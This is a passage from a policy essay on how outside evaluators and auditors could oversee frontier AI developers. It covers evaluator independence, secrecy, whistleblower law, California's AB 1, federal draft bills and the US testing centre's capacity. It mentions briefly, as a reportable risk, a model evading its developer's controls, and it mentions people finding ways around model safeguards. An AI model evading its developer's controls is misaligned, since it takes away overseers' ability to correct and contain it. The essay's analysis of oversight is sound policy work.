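The OpenAI case could make informal conversations with evaluators harder, whatever actually happened there. Downer argued that regulators learn from gossip which engineers to trust and which parts of a design worry people. An AI researcher might similarly tell an evaluator that a result looks too good, which could save weeks of testing in the wrong place. People who think they might lose their jobs over such a remark will probably give only approved answers. Boeing's procedures had a similar effect by restricting its representatives' direct contact with the FAA.

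Developers have secrets worth protecting, so they cannot let employees tell evaluators anything they like. A developer and an evaluator could agree which subjects staff may discuss freely and whom to ask about the rest. In aviation, the law Congress passed in 2020 forbids companies to stop people who act for the FAA from talking to FAA staff. METR's conversations with developers' employees have no such legal protection, since METR is a private organisation that depends on the developers' permission.

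Whistleblower laws offer some protection, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for employees and rewards for revealing what a company has hidden from its auditors, but neither measure would do much for a tester who has only a vague doubt.

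### Bills that would place evaluators in companies

California may go further than letting developers invite evaluators. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would strengthen SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, which the bill defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

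The bill would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and strengthen protections for whistleblowers. Developers would have to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The state could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). An evaluator's warning could therefore lead to action before an accident.

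California's attorney general is a sponsor of the bill, but the legislature has not voted on it yet. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill, expecting lawmakers to fix its technical problems.

The federal SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so about five more could appear before the evaluators arrived.

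Another federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, could undermine California's plan. It would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek notes that some of the tests and controls California wants to impose might then clash with federal law.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill Anthropic has offered Congress, under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists, such as a model evading its developer's controls.

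The proposals differ most in who chooses and pays the evaluators. Under AB 1, the state would assign them, so a developer could not pick the most lenient. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator would not lose a fee for an unwelcome finding but might still worry about not being hired again. The FAA's designees had a similar conflict of interest, since the manufacturers nominated them and paid their salaries. Brundage and colleagues would allow companies to pay for the lower levels of audit, with safeguards, but want the money for AAL-3 to come from elsewhere.

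The reporting duty in Anthropic's draft also seems narrow. An evaluator might find that a company tests its models carelessly but be unable to show that any model poses an imminent danger. At Davis-Besse, poor inspections of the reactor lid went on for years before anyone knew that acid had eaten through the steel.

### Evaluators' ties to developers

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

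METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

METR's reply deals with the worry about money, but not with friendships or the hope of a future job. The NRC limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant out of a similar concern. Such ties are difficult to remove without losing expertise. Someone who has trained frontier models is more likely to know which results to distrust, and former colleagues may tell her things they would not tell a stranger. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between developers and auditing firms, in either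 direction. A long wait would make auditors more independent, but it would also exclude many of the few people who can do the work.

Critics also use "capture" to mean that large companies seek regulation to hold back smaller rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that powerful AI models would resemble cars or aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. He wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before release. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

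Sacks's accusation concerns Anthropic's motives, but a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. Mowshowitz answers the same charge against AB 1 by pointing out that its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a fair reply for a bill that exempts smaller companies, but it would be weaker if later rules extended the same restrictions to those companies.

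Another weakness of Amodei's comparison with aviation is that AI models lack airliners' long service records. Pre-release tests and outside experts would give AI only part of aviation oversight, and Downer thinks that part alone cannot explain why the oversight succeeds. The tests and experts might still find serious faults, but nobody should expect them to make AI models as predictable as airliners.

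### Protecting secrets without isolating the auditor

Every person with deep access to a developer's systems might leak its secrets or lose them to a thief. The most valuable secrets are a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An auditor who works for several companies might also carry ideas from one to another.

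Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. Auditors of AI systems could work at the developer's offices or on computers that the developer monitors, and sign agreements that make them liable for leaks. Secure computing systems could let auditors run tests without seeing the model's weights or revealing their questions to the company. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

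These precautions could also make auditors less effective. A developer might give one team the training logs, a second the security records and a third the results of dangerous-capability tests, so that no single person could leak everything. But at Boeing and Davis-Besse, different offices each held part of the relevant information and nobody put it together. A lead auditor would need to see enough of each team's work to notice connections.

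Strict security can also discourage conversation. An auditor who reads files alone in a locked room may learn less than one who eats lunch with the engineers, even if the files she reads are more complete. Developers could reduce this problem by protecting the most dangerous material, such as model weights and instructions for making weapons, more tightly than discussions about how staff make decisions.

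### Keeping up with new models

An audit that lasts several months may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. Detailed tests before each release can also cause delays, and companies under pressure from competitors will want to shorten the tests.

According to Gomez and colleagues, the results of testing a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people discover new ways to get around its safeguards. Findings about logging, access controls and monitoring last longer, and findings about who makes decisions and how staff raise concerns last longest. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest examining a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they occur, and monitoring the fastest-changing systems automatically.

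An auditor who knows which testers are careful and whether managers listen to them can use much of that knowledge again when the next model arrives. This is a good reason for her to spend much of her time on people and procedures, as second-order regulation does. She would still need technical tests, because even a careful team can misunderstand a new model.

### The capacity of government testers

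Government evaluators would need an employer with enough money and expertise to support them. The United States has a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that budget would pay for at most about ten AAL-2 audits and leave nothing for the centre's own staff.

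CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then.

CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

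Critics worry that the White House could change or soften CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and more money would not remove the critics' worry. If CAISSI published its reports, outsiders could at least check whether its conclusions followed from its tests. The NRC publishes its resident inspectors' assessments, but CAISSI has stopped publishing, so the public can only guess what it has found since.

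The White House has so far preferred to rely on the companies. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations, which can hire specialists more easily than a government can. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. This would need fewer government experts than placing officials in every company, but it would still need some. Like the officer who reviewed the B61 bomb for the Air Force, a supervisor who could not follow the technical argument might fail to raise the alarm about a poor audit.
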